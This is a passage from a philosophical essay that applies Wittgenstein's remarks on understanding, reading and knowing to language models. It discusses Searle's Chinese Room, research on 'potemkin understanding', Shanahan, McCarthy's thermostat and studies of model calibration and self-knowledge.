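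Lupacchini also emphasises what Turing and Wittgenstein had in common, and suggests that Turing treated intelligence much as Wittgenstein treated meaning, as something that appears in use. She concedes that there is no explicit evidence that Wittgenstein's philosophy influenced Turing's work, but there is at least a little. In an essay of 1944–45 on reforming mathematical notation, which Floyd quotes, Turing says that Wittgenstein's lectures suggested his way of stating one principle, but that its shortcomings "should not be laid at [Wittgenstein's] door". The principle concerned types in logic, not whether machines calculate.

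## Understand, from the reading machine to the language model

Turing's clerks could work through a page of sums without understanding the problem the sums belonged to. A clerk who did understand it may seem to differ from them in something that went on in his mind while he worked. Wittgenstein examines the temptation to think this in §§143–184 of the *Investigations*, where he discusses a pupil learning to write series of numbers and people learning to read aloud.

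### A pupil who goes on

The pupil begins with the numbers from 0 to 9. The teacher writes them out for him to copy and perhaps guides his hand, but the rest depends on how the pupil responds. He may copy the figures in no particular order, or he may write 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, and then we are tempted to say that he has understood wrongly. Suppose he eventually carries on correctly by himself. Wittgenstein asks how far he has to get before we can say that he has mastered the system, and answers that nobody can state a limit. The pupil has to be right often, not just once in a hundred attempts.

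Wittgenstein imagines a critic who objects that continuing a series is only an application of understanding, and that the understanding itself is a state that gives rise to the correct use. He suspects the critic is thinking of how we derive a series from a formula. But people can apply a formula in more than one way, so to know whether the pupil has understood it, we again have to look at what he does with it.

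In §185 the pupil has practised adding 2 and has passed tests with numbers up to 1000. When his teacher asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil says that he went on in the same way. His earlier answers fitted both the rule the teacher meant and a rule of adding 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that. The teacher can explain again, but the pupil might take the explanation in his own way too. Commentators disagree about what makes 1002 the right answer on Wittgenstein's view, particularly since Saul Kripke published a sceptical interpretation in 1982. Raleigh thinks the answer must at least belong to a wider practice of counting that has a recognisable purpose and in which people let others correct them.

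### "Now I can go on"

Understanding can also come suddenly. In §151 A writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B looks for the rule, until B exclaims "Now I can go on!" Wittgenstein describes several things that might have happened. B may have tried formulas until the next number confirmed n² + n − 1. He may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8, 10. He may have recognised the series, or simply continued it, perhaps feeling that it was easy.

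None of these is the understanding. The formula might occur to someone who had seen it on a blackboard but had no idea how to use it, while a person who continues with 41 and 55 understands the series without thinking of a formula. We may suspect that the real process is hidden behind these more obvious ones. Wittgenstein asks why even something that happened in every case should be the understanding, and how anyone would know what to look for if the process is hidden.

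When the formula occurs to B, the circumstances justify him in saying that he can go on. He has learnt algebra, for example, and has used such formulas before. Wittgenstein suggests calling his words a "signal" rather than a description of these circumstances or a report of his state of mind. We judge whether he used the signal correctly by what he does next. If he gets stuck, we may say he was mistaken. But if someone has just dropped a tray of glasses beside him, we may say he could have gone on a moment ago and now can't.

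Wittgenstein accepts that experiences and processes often accompany understanding, and denies only that any of them is what we mean by the word. It would be odd to ask a man who has understood a word since yesterday whether he has understood it continuously, though we could ask this about a pain.

### Which was the first word he read?

Wittgenstein uses "reading" to mean only saying aloud what is on the page, or something similar, like playing from a score, whether or not the reader understands it. People feel that even this must involve a special process. A beginner who guesses a word may say exactly what a practised reader says, and may have the same conscious experience, so people conclude that two different mechanisms must be at work in their minds or brains.

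In §157 Wittgenstein imagines that we train people or other creatures to serve as reading machines. In the *Brown Book*, he says that children learn words by "training" in strictly the sense we use for animals, which learn by example, reward and punishment, and that sense fits here too. Early on, a pupil looks at a word and happens to make roughly the right sound. A visitor says that he is reading, but the teacher says that it was an accident. The pupil then gets further words right, and after a while the teacher says that he can read. Was the teacher wrong about that early word? Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil read first unless we define this, for instance as the first word in the first series of fifty that he reads correctly.

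He contrasts the pupil with a device that turns marks into sounds, perhaps as a pianola does, an example Raleigh also finds in the *Brown Book*. We could say that this device began to read only after someone connected certain parts with wires, and we could then name the first word it read. With the pupil, "reading" meant responding to written signs in certain ways, and people could use the word without knowing about any mechanism. Nobody doubts what the pupil did, so there is nothing left to find out about whether he was already reading.

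Someone may reply that we would find the answer if we knew more about the brain. One day a scientist might watch the "reading connection" form and tell us which word came next. Wittgenstein asks what we know about such things. If we feel that it *must* be so, he says, that only means we find this form of account very convincing. Raleigh agrees that it is a hypothesis but finds it extremely plausible, since scientists who study dyslexia are presumably studying the mechanisms that allow people to read.

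He is surely right about the science. But a scientist who used a change in the pupil's brain to decide which word he read first would give the question a new meaning, as the teacher does by counting fifty words. If she met somebody who read fluently without the usual connection in his brain, we would say that he could read and that his brain was unusual.

The reader's experiences don't settle the matter either. A man who has learnt a Russian sentence by heart and pretends to read it knows he is pretending. But suppose a drug makes a fluent reader feel that he is reciting from memory, although he has never seen the text before. We would hardly let his feeling decide whether he was reading. Defining reading as deriving sounds from letters doesn't help much either, since people can derive one thing from another in many ways. Wittgenstein compares the search for the essence of deriving to stripping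 an artichoke of its leaves to find the real artichoke. We use "read" for a family of cases and apply different criteria in different circumstances.

So one word can have different criteria for a pupil and for a device, and both uses can be legitimate. People go wrong when they expect what holds in one case to hold in the other. Someone who hears that the device's first word was "the" may suppose that the pupil must have had a first word too, even if nobody knows which. Someone else may insist that the device doesn't really read because it doesn't feel the letters guiding it. Both could still agree with the engineer and the teacher about everything that happened.

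A language model doesn't fit either example neatly. Engineers can inspect every number stored in it, as they can inspect the device's wires. But it gains its abilities through a vast number of small adjustments during training, not through the connection of a wire on a particular day. To find when a model first understood the word "because", researchers could test copies saved at different stages of training. They would have to decide how many right answers counted as understanding, and the date would depend partly on that decision.

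### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back, going only by the characters' shapes. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer running a program likewise handles symbols only by their shapes, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

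Wittgenstein could have agreed with much of this. He held that the signs of mathematics need a use outside mathematics, and the man in the room has no use for Chinese beyond exchanging signs for other signs. If someone passed in a note saying that the building was on fire, he would look up a suitable reply and stay where he was, while a person who understood Chinese would leave. By the ordinary criteria the man doesn't understand Chinese, and we can tell this without looking for anything missing in his mind.

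Searle draws a different lesson. He compares answering questions in Chinese with answering them in English, and holds that when he reads English he has something in him that he lacks when he handles the Chinese. He thinks it depends on the biochemistry of the brain. In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein describes the temptation to divide language into an "inorganic part", handling signs, and an "organic part", understanding them. Raleigh cites Searle as an example of this temptation. Wittgenstein answered that a sign gets its life from its use, so we don't need to add an inner process to bring it to life.

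The difference between them matters more if we change the example. Some critics proposed putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms that could fetch an apple when asked in Chinese. Searle answered that a man inside the robot would only receive more symbols, including some from the cameras, and would understand no more than before. That is true of the man, but the critics were asking about the robot. When a woman understands Chinese, we don't expect her nerve cells to understand it as well. The man's ignorance therefore doesn't show that the robot fails to understand, though the robot may be too unlike a human being in other ways to understand.

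### Right definitions and wrong examples

A language model can often define a concept as well as a textbook does. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked whether a good definition is as much evidence of understanding from a model as from a person. They begin with exams, which contain only a tiny fraction of the questions an examiner could ask. We trust exams anyway because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku he writes, so a few questions will reveal the misunderstanding.

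The paper states this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that gives each relevant piece of text the value 1 if it is valid under that interpretation and 0 if it isn't, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on all of them must be *f*\*. A person who answers them all correctly can't have misunderstood the concept. But a model's interpretation might be one that no person would have, so the model could pass the same test and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the façades known as Potemkin villages.

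They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. A correct definition served as the keystone, and 94.2 per cent of the models' definitions were correct. The researchers then had the models classify examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, produce new examples under set conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed a verse by pairing "soft" with "out", and when asked whether these words rhyme, it answered that they don't.

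The models failed on 40 per cent of the production tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. For classification, the paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1, so the models misclassified roughly 28 per cent of the examples.

A model might have an odd interpretation of a concept and apply it consistently. To check this, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the concept applied to what it had produced. Inconsistency averaged 0.22 on a scale from 0 (perfect consistency) to 1 (guessing), and ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

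In another test, each model wrote questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers. Claude correctly answered that two people are third cousins if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers, but then graded this answer as wrong. The average was 0.62 on the same scale, which means that about 31 per cent of the grades were inconsistent with the models' own answers.

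A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers never measured how often people fail the same tasks. It also complains that the scaling makes the rates look bigger. The complaint is fair for classification, but the post also halves the rates for production and editing, which the paper hadn't doubled. The post's author still regards the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and doubts that people would fail as often.

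The point about students is a good one, and Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede it. They say we might not trust a student who defines the quadratic formula until we have seen her apply it a few times. They therefore simulated a stricter test, which required some correct classifications as well as the definition. They found that passing it made the models only modestly more likely to get ten further questions right. To compare the models with people, they rely on examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make.

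Wittgenstein would not have been surprised that someone can state a definition but fail to apply it, since B can think of the formula without understanding the series. He might have objected more to the paper's formal standard. If understanding a concept means agreeing with *f*\* about every possible example, a poet who once miscounts the syllables of a haiku doesn't understand what a haiku is. People don't use "understand" so strictly, and many concepts have no single correct verdict on every case. The researchers took 40 of their psychological examples from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts judged which biases the posts showed, but sensible people might disagree with some of those judgments.

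But the paper is right that our tests depend on how people usually go wrong. In §142 Wittgenstein remarks that weighing cheese to set its price would lose its point if lumps of it often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. Similarly, asking for a definition is a convenient test because people who define a rhyme scheme correctly can usually recognise a rhyme. If models that give the correct definition often can't, an examiner who relies on it will expect too much of them. We can check this by comparing the examiner's predictions with what the model does.

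Apparently nobody has published a repeat of this test on the much more capable models of late 2026. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) reports something similar for puzzles that require a model to infer a rule from examples and apply it to new cases. The model Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten cases in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent. It did well with spatial concepts such as "above and below" and worse when it had to compare objects. Qwen3-32B, an older but larger model, had an accuracy of only 10.5 per cent, so these abilities can improve quickly. The newer model's mistakes also don't seem to be random. It was right a little over six times in ten on average, and if its chances had been the same for every case, it would have solved all ten in about 1 per cent of the puzzles instead of 23 per cent. It seems to have mastered some of the rules and not others,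 as a pupil might.

### Authors who have to explain themselves

AI has created a similar problem for judging people. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The 2027 conference therefore requires a video with each submission in which an author explains the work, though authors may still use AI.

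The committee need not doubt that the proofs are correct. A good proof used to be strong evidence that its author understood it, because it was so hard to write one without understanding it. Now someone can submit a proof and understand it no better than the man in the Chinese Room understands Chinese. An author who understands her proof can say why a step is necessary, or what would happen if we dropped an assumption. We counted these ways of going on as signs of understanding before anyone needed to ask for them.

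A video is only a partial test, since an author could memorise an explanation as a student memorises a definition. Her answers to questions she hadn't prepared for would be better evidence. Explaining a proof fluently is good evidence that a person understands it, partly because few people can do so without being able to do the other things that understanding involves. We would have to find out whether this holds for a language model before interpreting its result on the same test in the same way.

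### Whether a model's words mean anything

Some philosophers think that language models fail at an earlier stage, because their words have no meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) gives the example of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is actually a sports bat, and everyone else assumes she means that kind. Yet most people would say her statement is false, because she meant the animal. Her intention therefore helps determine what she said.

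They extend the point to all words. Any sound or mark could belong to countless possible languages, so they argue that speakers need intentions to connect it with one of them. In their view, a language model has no suitable intentions, because its training only teaches it to predict pieces of text. They conclude that its output is meaningless, although readers can still learn true things from it.

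Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that Sita's intention is implicit. On their view, it consists in the way her concept of a flying bat leads her to speak, and speakers don't have to choose a meaning deliberately each time. In a model, by contrast, the letters "bat" have the same numerical code whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true of the code that enters the model, but the model then combines it with the codes of the surrounding words, so the result differs between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. They also say that such numbers could be interpreted in many ways, but one could say the same about the activity of Sita's nerve cells.

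We normally find out which bat Sita meant by asking her. We trust her answer because it fits the rest of what she does, such as looking for gloves before she opens the window. A chatbot will also answer the question, but often we can check its answer only against more text. The case would be less clear if we asked the chatbot to deal with the bat and it telephoned a wildlife rescue service.

In a paper that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend the opposite view. Suppose Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Her new belief about him is false, since Gödel proved it, but when she repeats the claim, she is talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Language models also get their words from text in which people used them meaningfully, so Mandelkern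 and Linzen think the models' words can refer to things in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a point of Kripke's. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor, so a speaker has to *intend* to use a name as others do.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, this doesn't show that a model understands anything. Lucy can talk about Peano while knowing next to nothing about him. A recorded announcement can mean that the train is late, though nobody thinks the loudspeaker understands it. So a model's words could mean something even if the model doesn't understand them.

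Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, discusses a similar case, an announcement at an airport. Some philosophers say that if an employee's announcement is an assertion, the same announcement by a computer must be one too, since passengers learn the same thing from it. Almotahari answers that people who assert something give their word, and that they can do this only if they can cooperate with their listeners. Cooperative speakers respect what their listeners want to find out, and anyone who shows us this respect is owed respect in return. We don't owe language models respect, so they can't have shown it to us, and they can't make assertions. Almotahari thinks this raises a doubt about whether they know what words mean, but doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

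The argument assumes that we owe nothing to language models, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks we might. The step from assertion to meaning is also doubtful, since many people can read a foreign language well although they have never asserted anything in it.

### A game with one responsible player

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that people and language models take part in a language-game together, but that only the people bear responsibility in it. People decide whether an output is correct and answer for the consequences of using it, and the output counts for something only if they take it up. Fenoglio says this is true however capable the model is, and that a better model only makes it easier to forget. On this view, when a model's answer is wrong, the model hasn't made a mistake we could hold it accountable for.

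This describes much of how people use chatbots now. If a lawyer submits a precedent that a chatbot invented, the court will blame the lawyer. But it is less clear that the account tells us who *understands*. Fenoglio says no evidence about behaviour could show that a system has the required standing, because standing depends on its position among people who can challenge and sanction one another. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position. Wittgenstein, however, judges whether B has understood the series by what B goes on to do. A small child who can't yet be held responsible for anything may still understand "Give me the ball".

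In §2 of the *Investigations* a builder calls out "Slab!" and his assistant brings him one. Wittgenstein suggests in §6 that someone who acts on the call in this way understands it, though he adds that this depends on a particular training. If someone asks a program to shorten the second paragraph of a text and it shortens only that one, it has acted on the request in much the same way. We can say it understood the request, and if anyone is puzzled, we can retranslate this as "it did what I asked".

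In *Shared Minds*, Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026) draw on cognitive science and AI research to challenge the assumed divide between human understanding and what AI systems do. However, SciTechDaily's *Did Scientists Overestimate AI's Ability To Think Like Humans?* reports that Wei Liu and Nai Ding examined Centaur, a model its makers presented as a simulation of human cognition, and found that it was poor at grasping the intent behind questions.

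Further research may find closer similarities between language models and people, which could be a good reason to expect a model to go on to do what people do. But finding the same process in both would not by itself show that the process is understanding. Nor would a difference in process show that the model fails to understand, because we never checked for a particular process to decide whether people understand.

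"Understand" is also used in reproaches. If I ask an assistant to book a quiet room and he books one above the bar, I may say "You understood perfectly well what I meant". I am accusing him of carelessness or spite, and he may apologise or defend himself. If someone types the same sentence to a program, it will probably produce an apology. The user may be right to say that the program understood the request, but would be misled if they took the apology to mean that it had been careless and was now ashamed.

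## Know, from the alphabet to what a model knows

In §150 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that the grammar of "knows" is closely related to that of "can" and "is able to", and also to that of "understands". A teacher finds out whether a child knows the alphabet by asking her to say it, much as he would find out whether she can swim by watching her try. But we also use "know" for being informed of a fact, and sometimes in cases where there is nothing to find out. If someone says that a machine knows something, we need to ask which of these uses they mean.

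### Knowing the alphabet and knowing what one wishes

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein compares two questions. A man asked "Do you know the ABC?" will say that of course he does, meaning that the alphabet is a very simple thing to know. He could still be wrong, as he would discover if he left out a letter. Asked "Are you sure that it is this you wish?", he may say "Surely I must know what I wish", meaning that the question makes no sense, because in this case there is no such thing as doubting and then checking. Wittgenstein compares this to answering "Of course it has", without measuring, when someone asks whether a room has a length. The man might as well have said "Don't ask nonsense".

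Wittgenstein's remark about doubt covers only cases where "I wish" directly expresses a conscious wish, as when someone in a café asks for tea. He allows that people are often unsure what they want, and mentions those who feel a longing without knowing what they long for. He also mentions Bertrand Russell's idea that a wish is a kind of hunger, so that we learn what we wished for by seeing what satisfies us. In Russell's sense nobody could say "I wished for an apple but a pear has satisfied me", although people do say such things.

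In §148 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks when a person knows how to apply the rule of a series. Does she know it day and night, the way she knows the alphabet, or only while she is thinking of the rule? In a note nearby he asks the same about chess. If we know how to play only while making a move, and know the whole of chess during each move, then it is odd that knowing how to play should take such a short time and a game so much longer. The oddity comes from treating knowing as something that goes on, like playing. A sleeping chess player still knows how to play, but nothing need be happening in her that we could call "knowing chess".

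In §149 Wittgenstein objects to the idea that knowledge, such as the player's, is a state of the brain that explains what the person does. He says we would need two criteria for such a state, what the apparatus does and, separately, how it is built. We have both for a combination lock, because we can find out which numbers open it by trying them or by taking off the back and looking. But we don't look at a child's brain to find out whether she knows the alphabet.

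With facts, it usually makes sense to ask "How do you know?" A woman who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda may answer that she has seen a map or has been there. If she guessed, we will probably say that she didn't know, though in a quiz we may say she knew the answer because she gave it. Wittgenstein thinks that Socrates' question "What is knowledge?" makes the ordinary use of the word seem faulty because we can't answer with a definition. He replies that "knowledge" has no single exact usage, but that we can make up several exact ones that more or less agree with how people use the word. His imagined dentists did something similar when they said that a patient has toothache but doesn't know it.

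### A thermostat with three beliefs

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", made up such a usage for machines in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He thought it legitimate to say that a machine believes or knows something when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He thought it useful when it helps us understand how the machine is organised, predict what it will do, or repair it. Even if we have a complete listing of a program, we usually can't observe its state at a given moment, and simulating it may be far too slow. A description of its beliefs and goals may then be the best we can get.

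McCarthy writes *B*(*s*, *p*) for the statement that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*, and gives criteria for judging whether a proposed *B* is a good one, rather than defining belief by listing the behaviour that goes with it. The beliefs should be fairly consistent and should change sensibly as new information comes in. The machine's actions should be ones it "believes" will achieve its goals. We should also prefer to ascribe the fewest beliefs that account for its behaviour. This last criterion rules out ascribing beliefs to stones, because beliefs wouldn't help to explain anything stones do.

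McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when a room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribes three beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. The thermostat has no beliefs about who won the battle of Waterloo or about its own beliefs. He adds that it needn't understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language, not the thermostat's.

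We can easily restate "The thermostat believes that the room is too cold" as "The thermostat is in the state in which it turns on the heat". McCarthy admits that nobody needs to speak of beliefs to understand a thermostat, and says he chose the example partly to provoke. He does see a small advantage in speaking of beliefs, because thermostats measure temperature in different ways and the same description fits all of them.

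His own central heating is a better example. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. The psychological words helped him distinguish a device that has the wrong information from one that has the right information but can't act on it, and a plumber would look for these faults in different places. For the same reason, he would like to say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace.

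Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes John Searle making fun of McCarthy's proposal. Searle, whose Chinese Room argument came a year after McCarthy's paper, says he admired McCarthy's courage, and that he once asked him what beliefs his thermostat had and got the list of three in reply. The list is funny if "belief" means what it does when we say a guest believes the room is too cold. The guest may put on a jumper, complain to the host, or change his mind when shown a thermometer, while the thermostat only switches the heat.

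This counts against McCarthy's claim that the ascription is legitimate. By his own condition, it should tell us about the machine what it would tell us about a person, and it tells us very little of that. McCarthy wouldn't accept the objection, because he ascribes psychological words one at a time and refuses to discuss complaints of the form "unless it also does X". But his condition leaves him open to such complaints. His claim that the ascription is useful is harder to fault, and there is no sign that the words misled him about thermostats. He says what he means by them and which questions they leave out.

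### The intentional stance

McCarthy cites an early paper by Daniel Dennett, who discusses playing against a chess program as part of a general account of when we use such words. In Dennett's terms, we take the "intentional stance" when we predict what something will do by treating it as if it were a rational agent. We decide what it is trying to achieve and what information it has, work out what it would be reasonable to do, and predict that it will do that. We often take this stance towards people, as when we predict that a friend who has heard a forecast of rain will bring an umbrella.

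Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, gives everyday examples of the same habit in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). People say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, or that a phone thinks it is in the car park. Shanahan calls these phrases useful shorthand for processes whose details we don't know or care about, and harmless because nobody takes them seriously enough to ask the watch to get it right next time.

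He thinks the same words are harmless when applied to language models as long as everyone remembers that they are shorthand, but that this is harder to remember when a program talks so well. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests this is because, until recently, almost everything that could hold an open-ended conversation was human, so people learnt to treat fluent, relevant replies as a sign of a mind.

Shanahan's test works less well for a chatbot than for a watch. Telling a watch to try harder would be absurd, but he mentions research in which models did better at reasoning tasks when told to think step by step. A user who tells a chatbot to try again may therefore understand what she is doing. To show that she was misled, we would need some other sign, such as her expecting the program to be embarrassed by its first attempt.

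### Bob, BOT and Burundi

In Shanahan's example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so Alice asks BOT, a simple program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. She might reasonably say that Bob and BOT both knew. Shanahan asks whether "know" means the same thing in both cases.

When Bob answers, he understands that Alice has asked him something and wants to tell her the answer. If she doubts him, he can look at a map, ask someone better informed, or argue about it. BOT's designers instead place Alice's question at the end of a text she doesn't see, written like a script of a conversation with a knowledgeable AI agent. The language model then produces words that are likely to come next.

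One could say that the model at least "knows" which words tend to follow which, but Shanahan distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He suggests that anyone who doubts this ask whether knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little.

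He separates the model from the system that people build around it. He calls it a category mistake to say that the bare model knows Burundi is south of Rwanda, because all it does is predict sequences of words. We may say that the model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" would be a figure of speech. He thinks it does make sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but that BOT has none because it can't use "true" and "false" in all the ways we do.

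Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a language model can't know anything because it is *just* a program for predicting words. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says he didn't intend this and wishes he had written more carefully. His claim that language models don't literally have beliefs means that it isn't always appropriate to use the word "belief" for a model where we would use it for a person who said the same thing. He describes his whole project as a discussion of how to use words, in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later work.

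This later paper orders systems by how many caveats the word needs, from most to fewest. The bare model comes first because it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Next is a simple chatbot, which at least behaves in some way. After it come systems that also take in images, then those that fetch web pages or run programs, and finally those that control a robot or a figure in a simulated world. Shanahan thinks "belief" applies most naturally when someone finds something out and then acts or speaks differently. A person asked whether a pot over there is full can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't.

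By this standard, present AI agents have a much stronger claim to the word "know" than BOT had. A programming agent that says a test will pass can run the test, see it fail and correct both its statement and the program. A system doesn't have to be a robot to find things out, though Shanahan's example of the pot may suggest it does. His list includes systems that run programs, and an archivist can find things out just by reading files. Using a word far outside its usual setting isn't necessarily wrong either. Wittgenstein's dentists used "toothache" in a very unusual way, and he objected only to what this might lead people to think.

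Shanahan and his colleagues have also suggested treating what a chatbot says as role play. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this as a way to describe human-like talk without crediting the system with properties it may lack. It works well when a chatbot says it has been looking forward to the conversation, but it is less helpful when the chatbot answers a factual question. A theatre audience doesn't act on what it hears when an actor playing a waiter says that the kitchen is on fire, but Alice relies on BOT's answer about Burundi and is right to be annoyed if it is false.

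### Does a model know what it knows?

Shanahan writes that the mechanisms inside a bare language model can't in themselves be sensitive to whether the sentences it predicts are true. A few months earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had reported experiments in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that make this claim look too strong. They tested models made by the AI company Anthropic, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

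Their main measure was calibration. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. Suppose a model answers 200 quiz questions. It assigns a probability of 90 per cent to each of its first hundred answers, and 88 of them are right. It assigns 60 per cent to each of the rest, and 52 of those are right. The gaps are 2 and 8 percentage points, so the average error is 5. Kadavath and colleagues calculated the same kind of average over ten groups of questions. The larger models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests when the format suited them. They did worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

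Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If a program gave every option in a four-option quiz a probability of 25 per cent and picked one at random, it would be right about a quarter of the time. Its calibration would be perfect, though we would say it didn't know any of the answers. We also have to ask whether the model gives higher probabilities to the right answers.

To test this, the researchers had a model answer a question and then asked it whether the proposed answer was true or false. They called the probability it gave to "true" P(True). Answers with a P(True) above one half were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general, particularly when the model first saw some worked examples. So something in these models varied with the truth of their answers. A defender of Shanahan could say that it varied with what people accept as true, since the models had learnt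 only from text, and the paper describes the question as one about accepted truth. But most of us also relied on what other people accept to learn where Burundi is, and we still think we know it.

The title of the paper refers mainly to another measure, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". For this measure, the researchers trained a model to predict, before it had produced any particular answer, whether it would answer a question correctly. They first had it answer each question 30 times, with some randomness. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know", so the target prediction was two thirds.

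We don't usually speak of knowing this way. If Bob answered "Burundi" on twenty days and "Uganda" on ten, we wouldn't say that he two-thirds knew which country is south of Rwanda. We might say that he kept forgetting, or that he was guessing. The paper mentions a case, suggested by the AI researcher Owain Evans, in which the measure goes wrong. Asked to name a composite number (a product of smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100, a program that picks numbers at random will be right about three quarters of the time, so it gets a high score without knowing what a composite number is.

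The trained predictions were good on new trivia questions. Given one question that the largest model usually answered correctly and one that it usually didn't, the first had the higher P(IK) about 86 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. The figure fell to about 61 per cent on a story-completion task that the model hadn't trained on, and rose to 85 once the training included that task and two others.

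A good score might show only that the model can tell hard questions from easy ones. An experienced quizmaster can often predict which questions a contestant will get wrong, but that isn't self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues therefore compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different texts. Each predicted its own results slightly better than the other's.

We can retranslate "The model mostly knows what it knows" as "The probabilities this model gives for its answers being right mostly match how often they are right, and it can learn to predict which questions it will answer correctly". This is less catchy but omits none of the experiments' findings. The researchers define their terms and say where the predictions failed, so the title evidently didn't mislead them. They go a little further when they write that a model must have some knowledge of its own knowledge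 if it gives calibrated answers when people ask whether it knows something. That is true if we use "know" as they define it, but it doesn't follow that the model has looked into its own state and reported what it found.

The researchers read P(IK) from an extra output they had added to the model, so it could be low while the model still printed a wrong answer in a confident sentence. A user who has read only the title might instead expect a chatbot to say so when it doesn't know, as we expect of a person who knows what she knows. The researchers had tried having models state their confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and left it for later. When they tested models trained to be helpful and harmless, as commercial chatbots are, the probabilities were badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted how widely the models spread them. All these models date from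 2022, so we can't judge from the results how reliable a current chatbot's statements of confidence are, though the results do show what we would have to measure to find out.

### From answering to believing

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that ChatGPT literally knows things, and they reject the idea that "know" is only shorthand here. They argue that it also has beliefs and desires, makes plans and wonders about things. They leave out whether it is conscious, because they think that question is too hard and are not sure that "conscious" picks out any one thing.

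The argument begins with simple observations. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells us the answer is Paris. The argument then adds connections between such observations and other mental states. If something regularly gives the right answers to many different questions about a subject, it knows things about that subject. Anything that knows things also believes them. Answering a question is an action, and actions come with intentions and goals. So once we grant that the program answers questions, we have reason to grant nearly everything else.

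Cappelen and Dever have good replies to some common objections. One objection is that a language model is just autocomplete, the feature that suggests the next word on a phone. They reply that describing how a thing works doesn't show that it is nothing more. Michael Jordan was a basketball player, but that doesn't mean he was just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, and it is still worth a hundred dollars. Another objection is that models make silly mistakes. Children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever also imagine aliens with perfect memories who wrongly decide that humans are mindless because we can't recall what happened 742 days ago.

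They also devote a chapter to the suggestion that people who say "ChatGPT understands questions" are speaking loosely or pretending. One of their tests is whether speakers take such a statement back. A man who says it is three o'clock will usually correct himself if someone points out that it is two minutes past, but a teacher who says a chatbot knows more French history than her pupils may see nothing to retract when we remind her that it is a program.

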